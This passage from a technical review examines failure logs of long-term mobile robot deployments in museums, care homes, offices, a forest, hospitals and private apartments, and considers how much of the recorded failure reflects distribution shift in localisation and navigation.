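| Visitor stopped the interaction | 5,194 | – | – |
| Bumper pressed | 3,525 | 91% | 91% |
| Blocked navigation | 1,631 | 67% | 43% |
| Visitor walked away | 470 | – | – |
| Emergency button pressed | 340 | 49% | 49% |
| Lost position | 121 | 32% | 6% |
| Entered a closed area | 44 | 34% | 0% |

Both percentages are shares of all failures in the row. They are equal by definition for the bumper and the emergency button, because the robot can drive again as soon as someone pushes it or releases the button.

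Half of the "failures" are visitors ending a tour or another activity early. *Learning on the Job* (2022) explains that the museum is free and visitors get no instructions about the robot, so they can interrupt a tour or leave whenever they like. Someone who leaves after three exhibits may be bored, or may have seen what they came for. Del Duchetto and colleagues have good reason to study these early exits as social failures, but the exits provide little evidence about how the robot behaves in unfamiliar conditions. Excluding them leaves 5,661 failures.

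These figures can't be converted into an exact failure rate. Lindsey has covered over 1,300 km in 446 days of operation since 2018, but its failures have been counted only since 2019. Dividing failures by distance therefore gives a minimum of about four technical failures per kilometre. The 446 days also exclude periods when the robot was broken, and none of the seven failure categories covers worn parts or crashed programs, so Lindsey's log omits most of the ordinary faults that ended runs elsewhere.

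### When the robot asked for help

In the recorded figures, people in the Vienna care home were much less helpful than the museum's visitors. *Don't Make the Same Mistakes Again and Again* (Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and colleagues, 2018) analysed three STRANDS deployments there, which lasted just over a year in total. Over 160 km the robot needed 5,591 recoveries, or one every 28.6 metres. In 1,605 cases its own attempts failed and it asked someone to push it free. People gave help that let it continue in only 257 of these cases, or 16%. In the rest it abandoned the task, and a technician often had to rescue it remotely.

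In the museum, help got Lindsey moving again after 72% of technical failures. Part of the gap between Lindsey and the care-home robot comes from the problems that prompted their requests for help. Most of Lindsey's requests followed a pressed bumper and needed only a slight push. For blocked navigation alone, Lindsey's recovery rate falls to 43%. Lindsey also requested help as soon as it was stuck, whereas the care-home robot first tried to free itself, so its requests involved the harder cases.

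The people around the robots differed too. A visitor on a tour is already standing next to the robot and presumably wants it to continue. In the care home, some residents had severe dementia, the staff had other work, and the corridor may have been empty.

Asking for help rarely worked when the robot was lost. To recover, Lindsey had to move around in an open space or return to its charger, so it asked visitors to fetch a member of staff. Visitors or staff responded in 39 of 121 cases, and the robot regained its position in seven. Visitors can't see that a position estimate is wrong, whereas a pressed bumper is visible and has an obvious remedy. Bystanders can therefore do little about getting lost, which is one of the failures most likely to reflect a general limit.

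### Failing in the same place

About 80% of the care-home robot's requests for human help came from about 25 segments of its route map. On the worst segment, the robot asked for help 146 times and got it 19 times. Del Duchetto and colleagues conclude that failures depend strongly on location. Their counts don't account for how often the robot drove each segment, so a busy corridor could rank high without being especially difficult. But they also saw the robot fail repeatedly at the same spot.

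If a robot keeps getting stuck at the same doorway, the doorway was probably a problem on the first day, so such repeated failures don't look like the effect of gradual change. There may still be a distribution shift, because the building differs from the conditions the engineers tuned the robot for, but that shift doesn't grow over time.

One response is to keep the robot away from such places. The STRANDS engineers drew the permitted routes by hand and marked no-go zones on the map. Within those limits, the robot learned which routes to avoid. After each drive along a segment, it stored how long the drive took and whether it succeeded. The software then looked for patterns that repeat, such as a door that people close every evening. A model of this type gives the chance of success at time t as

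p(t) = p₀ + Σ aₖ cos(2πt/Tₖ + φₖ),

kept between 0 and 1. Here p₀ is the long-run average, and each term in the sum adds a cycle of length Tₖ, such as a day or a week, with its own strength aₖ and timing φₖ.

The planner used these chances in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose a route through a door takes 30 seconds and a detour takes 50. In the morning, when the door is nearly always open, the planner would choose the door. In the evening it would choose the detour, because a failed attempt at the door would waste more than the 20 seconds saved. Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues (2015), in *Now or later?*, tested the approach on long-term data from two offices and found that it predicted success better than a model with fixed probabilities.

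The method can learn that a door is closed every night, but it can't predict that someone will put a cabinet in front of the door one day. A robot that avoids a corridor also collects little new data about it, so it may keep avoiding the corridor long after someone has cleared it.

Del Duchetto and colleagues tried to improve the robot's response instead. A person signalled each failure and then drove the robot out of trouble, and the software learned to associate the manoeuvre with the pattern of nearby obstacles, regardless of location. In two test scenarios, after 40 examples of failure, the robot detected over 90% of failures and recovered from over 90% of those it detected. Unlike a no-go zone, a recovery learned this way could carry over to other doorways, but two scenarios are too few to show how widely.

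### How much of this was distribution shift

The table below sorts the events that ended a run or led an operator to act, using the causes the researchers give. "Unclear or other" includes restarts without a stated cause and two routine adjustments to TritonBot.

| Events | Ordinary fault | Someone interfered | Changed surroundings or lost position | Unclear or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRANDS: ends of runs, 2015 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
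| Sobi: unrequested interventions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoInspect: serious and fatal interventions, both sites | 11 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| TritonBot: operator's log, autumn 2019 | 28 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

Ordinary faults are the largest group in every row and account for 48 of the 76 events. Only four events involve changed surroundings or a lost position, and adding every unclear event would raise that share to about 20%. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because most of the events come from TritonBot and 14 of those are stalls caused by one recurring bug. Leaving out those stalls would not change the order of the groups.

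The second column is harder to classify. Strangers turned TritonBot's head, muted its microphone and pressed its emergency button. Anyone who puts a robot in a public hallway could expect some of these simple acts. Wang's log has about one such entry for every four working days, so they are edge cases only in the sense that the designers had not provided for them.

Most of the far more numerous interruptions are not distribution shifts either, if one judges the robot as a whole. A person in a corridor is an unmapped observation for the localisation software, but Sobi's designers expected people there and wrote routines that make the robot wait, try again and drive on.

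A smaller set of failures fits the definition better, including Sobi's calls for help when doors had changed since mapping and Lindsey's 44 entries into closed areas. Museum staff could close part of the gallery at any moment, sometimes with the robot already inside. The correct action then changed while the laser readings stayed the same, which makes this a small concept shift. The software detected it only because staff had entered the closure in the system.

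TritonBot's best-known mistake is a less certain example of out-of-distribution behavior. Its face recognition software mistook a round wall clock for a face, and the robot kept talking to the clock until the developers turned it around. Whether the clock was out-of-distribution depends on the software's training images, and a model can also make such a mistake on a familiar kind of image. The repair is more informative because the developers made the robot check for legs before greeting anyone, which should also stop it from greeting portraits and posters.

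Lost position and blocked navigation recur at nearly all these sites, but this is weaker evidence of a general limit than it would be if the robots were independent of one another. STRANDS, Lindsey, TritonBot and Sobi all used move_base, the ROS navigation package that preceded Navigation2. Lindsey and the STRANDS robots also came from the same manufacturer, and some of the same researchers worked on both. Lost position is more likely than blocked navigation to reflect a general limit, because TritonBot and Sobi used different localisation programs from the STRANDS robots and still lost their position.

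### What the logs leave out

These proportions cover only recorded failures on routes the robots were allowed to use. Both limits probably lower the apparent share of failures due to distribution shift.

TritonBot's muted microphone went undetected for an entire day. On the morning of October 15, 2019, the operator noted that no visitor had answered the robot the day before, but did not find the cause until four hours later. The speech software could not distinguish a muted microphone from a silent visitor. The battery gauge caused similar trouble by giving random readings, and the battery ran flat twice that autumn.

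*Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes two small humanoid robots that researchers put at a university help desk in 2019. A rare bug froze the conversation, but the robot kept moving its arms and looked busy until someone reset it. Once, a helper arrived to find its joints overheating. The team kept resetting the robot instead of taking it out of service for repair, because a failure only meant discarding some data. Nearby helpers can make a robot seem more reliable than it is if nobody counts the resets.

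All of these silent failures came from ordinary faults or interference, and people noticed them because the robot fell silent or stopped. Silent failures caused by changed surroundings could be harder to spot. Lindsey's 121 losses of position include only those its software detected. If the software had high confidence in a wrong position, the log would probably show blocked navigation or nothing at all. Del Duchetto and colleagues presumably had a person signal failures in their learning experiment because the navigation software could miss some.

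Restricted routes prevent failures. STRANDS had its no-go zones, and Wang surveyed the building's Wi-Fi and cut the blind spots from TritonBot's tour. Stuede and colleagues had planned for Sobi to drive between buildings, but door sills 20 to 30 mm high kept it inside. They also hung a poster full of pictures and text above its charger so that it could easily find its position after charging. These decisions were sensible, but they mean that the logs contain few or no failures from the places the engineers expected to be hardest.

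Wang paused TritonBot on October 9 and November 13, 2019, when events took over its hallway. Someone also put up a curtain for the second event. These were two of the best opportunities that autumn to see how the robot coped with a changed building, but the log couldn't record any navigation failures because the robot was paused.

Near misses are the hardest to count. One chapter of Wang's dissertation says that TritonBot lost its position only once in the first month, when about ten people surrounded it. Another says this happened about twice a week, and that the robot always recovered after driving a short distance. The two chapters may differ on whether a loss counts as a failure if the robot recovers on its own. A robot that passes a few centimetres from someone's foot without touching it leaves no log entry.

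Intervention counts also leave out failures that nobody stepped in to fix. In the first AutoInspect deployment, 57 of 730 inspection actions failed, but the operators logged only 25 interventions.

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that teams plan from the start to log missed dockings, network drops, clock drift and recovery time. These logs would give a better count of ordinary faults. To measure distribution shift, researchers also need to know how often the robot passed each place and what had changed there. STRANDS and TritonBot stored the outcomes of drives along each route segment, which show how often the robot passed. Researchers would still need a dated list of changes to the building, such as moved cabinets and newly closed doors, kept by someone who doesn't know when the robot failed.

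## How failure rates vary with change in the surroundings

Most of the logs from offices, museums and care homes record failures but not how much the building differed from the robot's map. The CoBots' log is more useful here because the same robots worked on several floors, and researchers measured how much of what the robots saw on each floor was on the map.

Biswas and Veloso set out to have robots drive 1,000 km autonomously in ordinary buildings, a goal they called the 1,000-km Challenge. Between May 2011 and November 2014, four CoBot robots covered 1,006 km in 3,199 runs on 12 floors of three buildings. In 3,003 of the runs, or 94%, nobody had to correct the robot's position. The other 196 runs needed 222 corrections in total, with at most three in any run.

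The robots had inexpensive sensors. Their laser scanners had a range of 4 metres, while the longest hallway was about 50 metres long, so in the middle of a hallway a robot usually detected the side walls but neither end. It had to estimate its position along the hallway from its wheel rotations and whatever else came into view.

### Two ways to treat a chair that is not on the map

Until January 2014 the CoBots used Corrective Gradient Refinement (CGR), a variant of the method that keeps many guesses of the robot's position. Biswas and Veloso, in *Localization and Navigation of the CoBots Over Long-term Deployments*, explain how it scores a guess x. The software works out from the map which walls the robot should see from x. It discards every laser reading that has no such wall in its direction, and every reading from a surface that faces a different way from the wall. For each remaining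 reading i, it measures the distance dᵢ between the reading and the wall. The score is

p(y | x) ∝ exp(−Σ dᵢ² / 2fσ²),

where y stands for the readings, σ is the sensor's typical error, and f corrects for the fact that neighbouring readings usually come from the same object.

Before choosing among the guesses, CGR shifts each one in the direction that raises its score. In a hallway, this moves the guesses to the right distance from the side walls but leaves them spread out along the hallway, where the position is uncertain. On a 374-metre test route, 20 guesses with CGR gave smaller average errors than 200 guesses with the standard method.

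CGR gets no information from a reading that it discards. On a floor full of furniture, few readings may be left.

From February 2014 the robots used Episodic Non-Markov Localization (EnML), which also uses objects that are missing from the map. *The Quest For "Always-On" Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2019) describes how EnML sorts readings into three classes: permanent features such as walls, movable objects that are standing still, and moving objects. The robot uses walls to find its position on the map. It can't do this with a chair that isn't on the map, but if the chair was three metres ahead a moment ago and is two metres ahead now, the robot has moved one metre. EnML searches for the path that best fits both the walls and the chairs. It does not track moving objects. When only the permanent map links the robot's present position to its earlier ones, the software ends that "episode" and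 discards the history.

EnML still needs walls because it relies on a map of things that don't change, as Nashed and Biswas (2020) note in *Curating Long-Term Vector Maps*. According to *Probabilistic Object Maps for Long-Term Robot Localization* (2021), the position estimate can drift where few of those things are visible, because the robot can use the chairs only to work out how far it has moved since it first saw them.

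### Six floors compared

*The Quest For "Always-On" Autonomous Mobile Robots* reports the distance between interventions and the median share of readings in each class for six floors of one building. The last column is EnML's distance between interventions divided by CGR's.

| Floor | On the map | Unmapped, still | Moving | Km between interventions, CGR | Km between interventions, EnML | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
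| 4 | 12.0% | 67.7% | 15.6% | 0.62 | 4.42 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 64.2% | 23.8% | 11.9% | 1.23 | 9.49 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 69.6% | 22.8% | 6.7% | 8.61 | 9.48 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 73.1% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 5.58 | 9.02 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 70.5% | 22.0% | 7.0% | 6.04 | 19.36 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 67.2% | 24.0% | 7.6% | 5.33 | 20.05 | 3.8 |
| All | – | – | – | 4.79 | 8.13 | 1.7 |

*The Quest For "Always-On" Autonomous Mobile Robots* attributes the differences between floors to movable objects and changes over time. Floor 4 fits this explanation. With CGR, the robots needed help there 9 to 14 times as often per kilometre as on floors 6 to 9.

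The other floors fit less well. Floor 7 had the largest share of mapped readings but never the longest distance between interventions. Across the six floors in the table, the rank correlation between mapped readings and distance is 0.77 with CGR and 0.14 with EnML, where 1 means the two orderings agree exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.89 with so few floors.

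Some of the distances are also based on very few interventions. Floor 9 had eight in three and a half years, and floor 8 had eleven. Floor 5 had six, and Biswas and Veloso gave no CGR figure for it in 2016 because they had too little data, but the 2019 paper gives 1.23 km. The overall averages also don't match the totals. Dividing 1,006 km by all 222 interventions gives 4.5 km, which is below the average for either method, so those averages must leave out some runs or count them differently.

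More than 80% of the interventions came within the first 0.5 km of a run, which Biswas and Veloso attribute largely to operators entering the wrong starting position. They may be right, but the 80% figure alone is weak evidence for this, because the average run was 0.31 km long. If run lengths were exponentially distributed, about 80% of all driving would fall within the first 0.5 km anyway.

If wrong starting positions cause most interventions, the distance between interventions partly measures how often someone started a robot. The first 1,082 runs, up to January 2013, averaged about 120 metres. By subtraction, the remaining runs averaged over 400 metres. Longer runs mean fewer starts per kilometre, which would raise the distance between interventions even if localisation did not improve. EnML ran only in the last ten months, so it may have benefited from the longer runs.

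However, longer runs and more practised operators should have helped on every floor, whereas the gain from EnML varied widely. It was sevenfold on floor 4, where two thirds of the readings came from still, unmapped objects, and close to nothing on floor 6. This difference is the best evidence in the table that unmapped objects caused the trouble. Floor 5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because its share of still, unmapped objects was the same as floor 9's and EnML does not use the moving ones.

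So the evidence comes mainly from floor 4, which had 34 interventions in 158 runs. Many robots would probably have trouble on a floor where seven readings in eight don't match the map. But the share of unmapped readings doesn't measure change over time, because the CoBots' maps left out furniture from the start and floor 4 already differed from its map on the first day. By the four tests, failures rose with a measured difference between the map and the building, but these figures don't show whether they rose as the building changed.

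The robots' ordinary accuracy did not suffer much on floor 4. Biswas and Veloso put 46 markers on the building's ceilings and compared the robots' estimated positions with their true positions whenever a robot passed under one. The average error was 35 cm on floor 4 and 37 cm on floor 7. Unmapped objects seem to have made the robots get lost more often without making them noticeably less accurate the rest of the time, so average accuracy would have been a poor warning sign.

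### Trouble spots, glass and a crowd

Within a floor, position errors occurred in a few places. Biswas and Veloso divided the number of errors at each location on floor 7 by the number of visits, an adjustment that was not made to the care-home counts. In the worst area, the robots made 10 errors in 263 visits, or 3.8%. Many other areas also differed from the map or changed constantly but caused no difficulty, so change alone was evidently not enough to make the robots fail.

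Failures that cluster in one place don't prove a distribution shift either. When the robots crossed the expansion joints of the building's bridges at normal speed, the jolt sometimes cut the electrical contact to the computer's USB ports and stopped them. This was an ordinary fault, but on a map of failures it would look like a difficult location. The developers lowered the speed limit on those half-metre stretches from 0.75 to 0.3 metres per second, and the problem did not return.

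Glass walls might have been the most dangerous feature of the building, since neither the laser nor the depth camera could detect them. The developers gave every route segment a "virtual corridor" of fixed width. A robot could step around an obstacle only within that width, so nobody could lure or crowd it towards the glass. Biswas and Veloso report that no robot ever came close to hitting a glass wall. This protection depended on accurate localisation, because the robots used their estimated position to stay inside the corridor.

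An incident on a glass-walled bridge shows how this could go wrong. During an open house, a CoBot crossed the bridge with few features to localize against except radiators, which its laser could detect only at shallow angles. Its wheels slipped, making its estimate of the distance travelled uncertain. The software that detects flat surfaces then classified a group of visitors at the far end as a wall. One of the robot's candidate positions did have a wall in front of it, and the estimate settled on that position. The robot then expected an opening in the corridor too early and stopped in front of a real wall.

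Glass, slipping wheels and people were each familiar, but the combination was rare and led the robot to a definite but wrong estimate of its position. The developers tightened the test for flat surfaces, which reduced such mistakes but made the software miss some real walls that reflect poorly.

### Maps that follow a timetable

Some changes recur at regular times. The STRANDS robots used such cycles to predict blocked routes, with a method called Frequency Map Enhancement (FreMEn). In *FreMEn*, Krajník, Fentanes and colleagues apply the same model to the visual features a robot uses to recognise a place. They use a Fourier transform to split the record of when a feature was visible into cycles of different lengths, and they keep the few strongest.

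A robot can recognise places by looking for the features that a model predicts will be visible. In an office, a robot photographed eight places every ten minutes for a week and then had to recognise them on one day of the following week. In a Prague park, another robot photographed five places once a month for a year and had to recognise them on three runs during the next year. In both tests, using the predicted features led to fewer errors than always using the most stable ones. The park test is more interesting because it spans a full cycle of leaves growing and falling, but three runs at five places make a small sample.

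In a later version, Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues, in *Persistent Localization and Life-long Mapping in Changing Environments*, added a short-term memory. If the robot last saw a map cell in state s (1 for occupied, 0 for free), and Δt has passed since then, the probability that the cell is occupied is

p = s·e^(−Δt/τ) + f·(1 − e^(−Δt/τ)),

where f is the prediction from the cycles and τ is the average time between changes. Suppose τ is four hours and the robot has just seen an open cupboard door. Ten minutes later, the sighting still has a weight of 96%. After twelve hours its weight is 5%, and the prediction depends almost entirely on the door's usual timetable.

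Cupboards were the main difficulty in the office where Krajník and colleagues ran their tests. Staff tended to leave the doors open by day and close them at night. An open cupboard made a 1.5-metre-wide corridor look 2 metres wide to a laser scanner and shifted its apparent centre by 25 cm. The researchers took data from 20 passes through the corridor, limited the laser's range to different distances, and compared the position estimates with measurements from ceiling cameras. At short range, the predicted map gave significantly better estimates than a fixed map. At the full 20-metre range, the gain was marginal because the laser could nearly always reach something that had not changed.

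The same cupboard door can therefore be a serious shift for a robot with a short-range scanner, like the CoBots', but a negligible one for a robot that sees the whole office. The number of changes in a building won't predict failures unless one also knows what the robot can see.

In this test the method considered only cycles of a day or less, so it couldn't have learned that an office is empty at weekends. It also rejects a new map that differs too much from the prediction, to keep mapping errors from corrupting the model. If someone rearranged the whole office overnight, this check might reject a correct map.

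### Day and night on one path

Cameras depend on light much more than laser scanners do. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from 2019 or earlier in which a small tracked robot repeated one path through a Czech forest park 178 times over three months. A person first drove the robot along the path while it stored images. On later trips, the robot looked for the same visual features and steered to reduce the sideways shift between the stored view and the current one. The weather varied from clear to light rain, and at night the robot used its searchlight.

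The experiment compared several ways of maintaining the stored images:

| Method | What it does after each trip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Static map | Changes nothing | Stable in similar light, but failed when day turned to night |
| Latest map | Replaces everything with the newest view | Drifted off after many trips |
| Score-based map | Replaces the 5% of features with the worst record | Second most accurate; guided the robot from late afternoon into night |
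| FreMEn map | Does the same, and uses the features expected at that hour | Most accurate |

The latest map failed because small errors added up. Each time the robot drove slightly off the path, it stored the view from the wrong spot, and the next trip started from that error. Constantly updating the map is therefore not a safe way to handle change. The two best methods both lowered a feature's score when it led to a wrong match but not when it was merely absent, so a tree that disappeared in the dark kept its score.

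Halodová and colleagues ranked the methods by replaying the recorded images and measuring how well each aligned them. During the live drives, they switched methods and restarted whenever navigation failed, so the study doesn't give failure rates per kilometre. It also covers only one path over three months, which is too short to include a full change of seasons.

### Snow

Snow changes the shape of the ground as well as its appearance. *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a half-tonne robot in a forest north of Quebec City. In March 2025, the robot tried to repeat a route of about 570 metres using maps from three earlier dates.

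| Map recorded | Age in March | Snow when recorded | Share driven autonomously, with radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 days | 1.07 m | 100% |
| January | 44 days | 0.92 m | 91.8% |
| November | 113 days | none | 84.1% |

The last figure makes the decline look gentler than it was. With the November map, the robot drove only 218 metres by itself, 38% of the route, before it lost its position for good at a sharp turn and the team gave up.

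The maps differed in more than age. In November the robot had wheels and could turn on the spot, but by March it had tracks and could not turn that way in deep snow. With the January map it never lost its position, but a person had to take over because snowdrifts had made the old path too difficult to drive. One run per map is also too few to separate the causes.

With the November map, the laser scanner lost its position between snowbanks up to three metres high. The team set the software to ignore everything less than 1.5 metres above the sensor, and the robot could then find its position from trees and other tall objects. Boxan and colleagues point out that this would not help much on open tundra, so the fix is useful only in snowy places with tall landmarks.

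In a larger, later study of the same forest, *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 km on six routes over twelve months, in temperatures from −34 to 25 °C, and ran nine localisation and mapping programs on the data. The simplest program, which used only wheel rotation and motion sensors, was off by an average of 3.6% of the distance, measured over stretches of 100 to 300 metres. Programs using a laser scanner did better. Among camera programs that did not correct themselves at places they had visited before, the best was off by 8.7%, although its developers had reported 0.29% on a standard indoor test.

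Most of that gap is unrelated to the seasons. Software for recognising familiar places, for example, did poorly all year because one stretch of forest road looks much like another. One radar program, built for a different kind of environment, wrongly recognised places thousands of times, which raised its average error by 44 percentage points.

Camera programs, however, performed worse in winter, and Boxan and colleagues traced the reason. These programs estimate how far the camera has moved mainly from details on the nearby ground, in the lower half of the image. In one program, the share of details that came from there fell from 56% in summer to 1.8% in winter, because fresh snow is nearly blank. The fewer details the program found on the ground, the larger its error. Even in winter, the programs performed much better on ploughed roads or where another vehicle had left tracks. This evidence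 is stronger than a comparison of seasons alone because it links the errors to a specific, measured change.

The seasons hardly affected the laser programs when they only had to track the robot's movement. Their scanner had 128 beams and could detect the treetops, which snow doesn't bury. A cheaper scanner with a narrower view might not do as well. *FoMo* (2026), which describes the forest recordings, notes that satellite positioning is harder in summer than in winter because dense leaves block more of the signal.

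Finding a position on an old map was harder. Boxan and colleagues made maps in June, October and January and tested them on recordings from August, November and March. One camera program lost its position within 100 metres in every test, and another never found its position. Both failed even within one season, with the June map in August. One laser program worked well throughout. Another finished the route in March with the June map, but its error reached 44.5% of the distance.

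The study counted a run as a failure only if the program stopped early, so it did not count that last run, which would be a silent failure on a working robot.

### Which changes a robot can learn

The studies suggest that a robot can learn some changes from experience and not others.

| Change | Does it come back? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Day and night | Daily | A fixed camera map failed at nightfall; a timetable of features did best |
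| Cupboard doors in an office | On most working days | A predicted map helped robots with short-range sensors |
| Leaves | Yearly | A model from one year helped on three runs in the next |
| Snow | Yearly, but never in quite the same form | A map from before the snow failed partway |
| Chairs in cafés and atria | Not in the same positions | An updated map would be wrong again the next day |
| A crowd at an open house | Rarely | A robot took the visitors for a wall |

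Often only part of a change is predictable. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a robot can learn the hour when a corridor is crowded, but not the paths that people will take. Snow returns every winter in Quebec, but its depth and texture vary. Boxan and colleagues' robot drove easily through 40 cm of fresh snow in November but got stuck in about the same depth of wet snow in April. A robot that had learned to judge snow by its depth would have made the wrong decision in April.

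Learning a cycle also takes at least as long as the cycle itself. A robot can collect data from dozens of nights in a couple of months, but one installed in spring has no experience of winter when the first snow falls. Yearly changes are therefore new to most robots that encounter them, even though they are predictable in principle. According to a literature review that Boxan and colleagues cite, only 8% of methods for long-term localisation and mapping explicitly deal with the seasons.

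Robots cause some of the changes in their surroundings. An office worker blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes in reaction to the CoBots' noise, and the robots wore tracks into the carpets of several hallways by driving along exactly the same line. Recordings made before the robots arrived could not have contained either change. The number of such reactions probably depends on how often a robot passes and how much it annoys people, so a quiet trial with one robot may be a poor guide to how people will react to a busy fleet.

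## Case studies from hospitals and private homes

Comparing floors or seasons can show how often a robot gets lost, but not whether this bothers the people around it. Some researchers have placed one robot design in several hospital wards or homes and then talked to the people there. Their case studies cover far fewer kilometres than the CoBots' log but explain more about what went wrong.

### One delivery robot, two kinds of ward

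TUG, a robot made by Aethon, carries drugs and linen through hospitals, rides the elevators by itself and announces its arrival. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) found that staff on post-partum units, which care for mothers and newborns, built the robot into their routines, while staff on medical units resisted it. The medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions and thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits to them. The robot also repeatedly had trouble in their busy, cluttered corridors.

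A blog post about the study, Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, quotes a worker on the post-natal ward who called the robot "my buddy". Staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying, partly because it couldn't tell whether it had come at a good time. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, explains the difference by noting that the post-natal unit had fewer emergencies and a maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients and was always there to load the linen. Some of the robot's success on that unit was therefore due to this worker's availability.

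Clutter on the medical units blocked the robot's navigation, a failure that is also common in the logs from offices and museums. The interruptions were a different problem, because the robot reached its destination but still made someone's work harder, and its log would probably record a completed delivery.

The kind of distribution shift behind a badly timed delivery depends on what the robot can sense. A nurse at a desk presumably looks the same to TUG on either ward, but announcing the delivery at once is fine on one ward and often wrong on the other. This difference is a concept shift. If the robot could also sense how busy the nurse was, a single rule, such as waiting until the nurse is free, would suit both wards. Only the share of busy moments would then differ between the wards, which is a covariate shift.

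Calling a failure "out-of-distribution" is useful only if the designers' assumption holds in some places and fails in others. A behaviour that irritates people everywhere is a poor design. In Mutlu and Forlizzi's comparison, post-partum staff accepted the same interruptions that staff elsewhere resisted, which suggests a real difference between sites. But the units differed in patients, workload and clutter at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the resistance.

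Yardi's *Medical Robots*, an undated article, puts the number of TUG robots in hospitals at 450. It also gives a company figure, apparently from TUG's maker, that remote staff solve 97% of the problems the robots signal. For the other 3%, they ask a hospital employee to move the robot or the bed blocking its way.

That 3% is a share of problems, not deliveries, so it doesn't measure how often the robots get stuck. If each of the 450 robots signalled one problem a day, hospital staff would have to help 13 or 14 times a day. If each signalled 20, staff would have to help 270 times a day, and the company could still report 3%. Neither number would include the times a nurse pushes a cart aside before the robot has to stop.

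### Ten apartments, one robot

In a private home, nobody is on duty to load the robot or clear its path. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) describes the placement of a wheeled robot called Giraff-X with older adults who lived alone in Milan and in Badajoz, Spain. The results cover a total of 132 weeks in ten apartments between September 2019 and April 2020, with at least ten weeks in each.

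A few times a day, the robot left its charger and looked for the resident to deliver a reminder, ask a question or request a weight measurement. It used motion sensors in the rooms to choose where to look first. It navigated with a laser scanner, a fixed map from the day of installation and the standard ROS navigation software, and it reset its position estimate whenever it docked.

The ten robots drove 13.9 km and lost their position 455 times, or once every 31 metres. Because they stood idle 98% of the time, that was only one loss every two days. Luperto and colleagues write that a robot's own recovery routines usually failed and it had to ask the resident for help. If that holds for all 455 losses, residents received more than 200 such requests.

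The table compares the apartments. The distances and the last column are calculated from the study's counts, which cover the three most common kinds of visit.

| Apartment | Metres driven per loss of position | Visits requested | Success rate, attempted visits | Success rate, all requested visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan 1 | 35 | 209 | 94% | 89% |
| Milan 2 | 54 | 208 | 89% | 86% |
| Milan 3 | 36 | 72 | 78% | 68% |
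| Milan 4 | 12 | 117 | 98% | 47% |
| Milan 5 | 36 | 116 | 85% | 69% |
| Badajoz 1 | 21 | 284 | 91% | 76% |
| Badajoz 2 | 50 | 162 | 82% | 74% |
| Badajoz 3 | 17 | 141 | 80% | 64% |
| Badajoz 4 | 53 | 74 | 84% | 70% |
| Badajoz 5 | 25 | 156 | 75% | 66% |
| All | 31 | 1,539 | 86% | 73% |

The robots had the same hardware and software, but the one in one apartment drove more than four times as far before getting lost as the one in another. The robot in Milan 4 got lost most often per metre but had the highest success rate on attempted visits, because the system cancelled or never started 61 of the 117 visits. Only one of the other 56 failed.

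Luperto and colleagues count a cancelled visit as a good outcome because the robot detected that it couldn't succeed. This is reasonable for the roughly 5% of requested visits that the robots cancelled because the resident was out, but less convincing for the 7% they skipped because the system was offline. In both cases, a resident who needed a reminder didn't get one.

The choice of measure also changes how the apartments compare. The rank correlation between distance per loss and success is −0.2 for attempted visits and 0.56 for all requested visits, but neither is significant with ten homes. How often a robot gets lost appears to be a poor predictor of how often it completes its task, as expected if the rest of the system can compensate.

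Within an apartment, the robots tended to lose their position near tables and chairs. The robot in Badajoz 3 lost its position 79 times, mostly in a central room that held a dining table and the robot's charger. Luperto and colleagues suggest that people often moved the furniture or that parts of the map resembled each other, but they couldn't tell which was responsible. Only the first cause would mean that the apartment had changed since it was mapped. Giraff-X comes from a different maker than the other robots that got lost among furniture, but it shared its navigation software with several of them.

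### What earlier tests had missed

In the laboratory, navigation, docking and speech recognition each succeeded well over 90% of the time. The team then ran a nine-day trial in a furnished apartment in Milan, with about as many visits as a month of normal use. Three of the 116 visits (2.6%) ended in failures that needed manual recovery. In the ten homes, 177 of 1,307 attempted visits (13.5%) failed. The two studies probably defined failure differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

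The short trial revealed two problems. The robot often parked so close to the resident that it had trouble manoeuvring back out, which contributed to 22 failed docking attempts. It also slowed down badly in passages less than 70 cm wide. The team had already seen this in the laboratory, where narrow doors were rare, but had greatly underestimated how often it would happen in a home, where they were common.

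Early in the main study, a microphone in Milan 5 wrongly registered a call for help at midnight. The robot spent half an hour looking for the resident, who was asleep behind a closed bedroom door. It then got stuck at a half-closed door on the way back to its charger and asked aloud for help. The resident got up, cancelled the task and went back to bed. Two hours later the robot's battery was nearly empty, so it woke him again.

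Luperto and colleagues had designed and tested responses to a false call, an unreachable resident and night-time, but only one at a time. The CoBot that mistook visitors on a glass bridge for a wall had also met a combination of familiar conditions. Testing every pair or triple of conditions quickly becomes impractical, and a short trial is unlikely to produce rare combinations by chance.

### What the remote supervisors found out

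Technicians could watch each robot through a web page and replay past events. When residents called because something seemed wrong, the technicians looked up what had happened. Talking with residents let the technicians distinguish problems that would have looked alike in a log.

One resident came home after a few days away and found the robot switched off in the middle of a room. It had lost contact with its charger and tried to dock again in a completely dark apartment. The laser scanner works in the dark, but docking relied on a camera that had to see a marker above the charger. Perception failed because of a clear but predictable distribution shift. The team designed a lamp with a motion sensor to hang above the charger, but the pandemic kept them from installing it.

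A few days after the midnight incident, the resident of Milan 5 called again because the robot was standing motionless in a room. This time it was working correctly, but he had stopped to watch it and was blocking its path. Other residents reported the same thing, and the residents learned to step aside once the technicians had explained the cause. The logs would then show fewer blocked routes, even though nobody had changed the robot.

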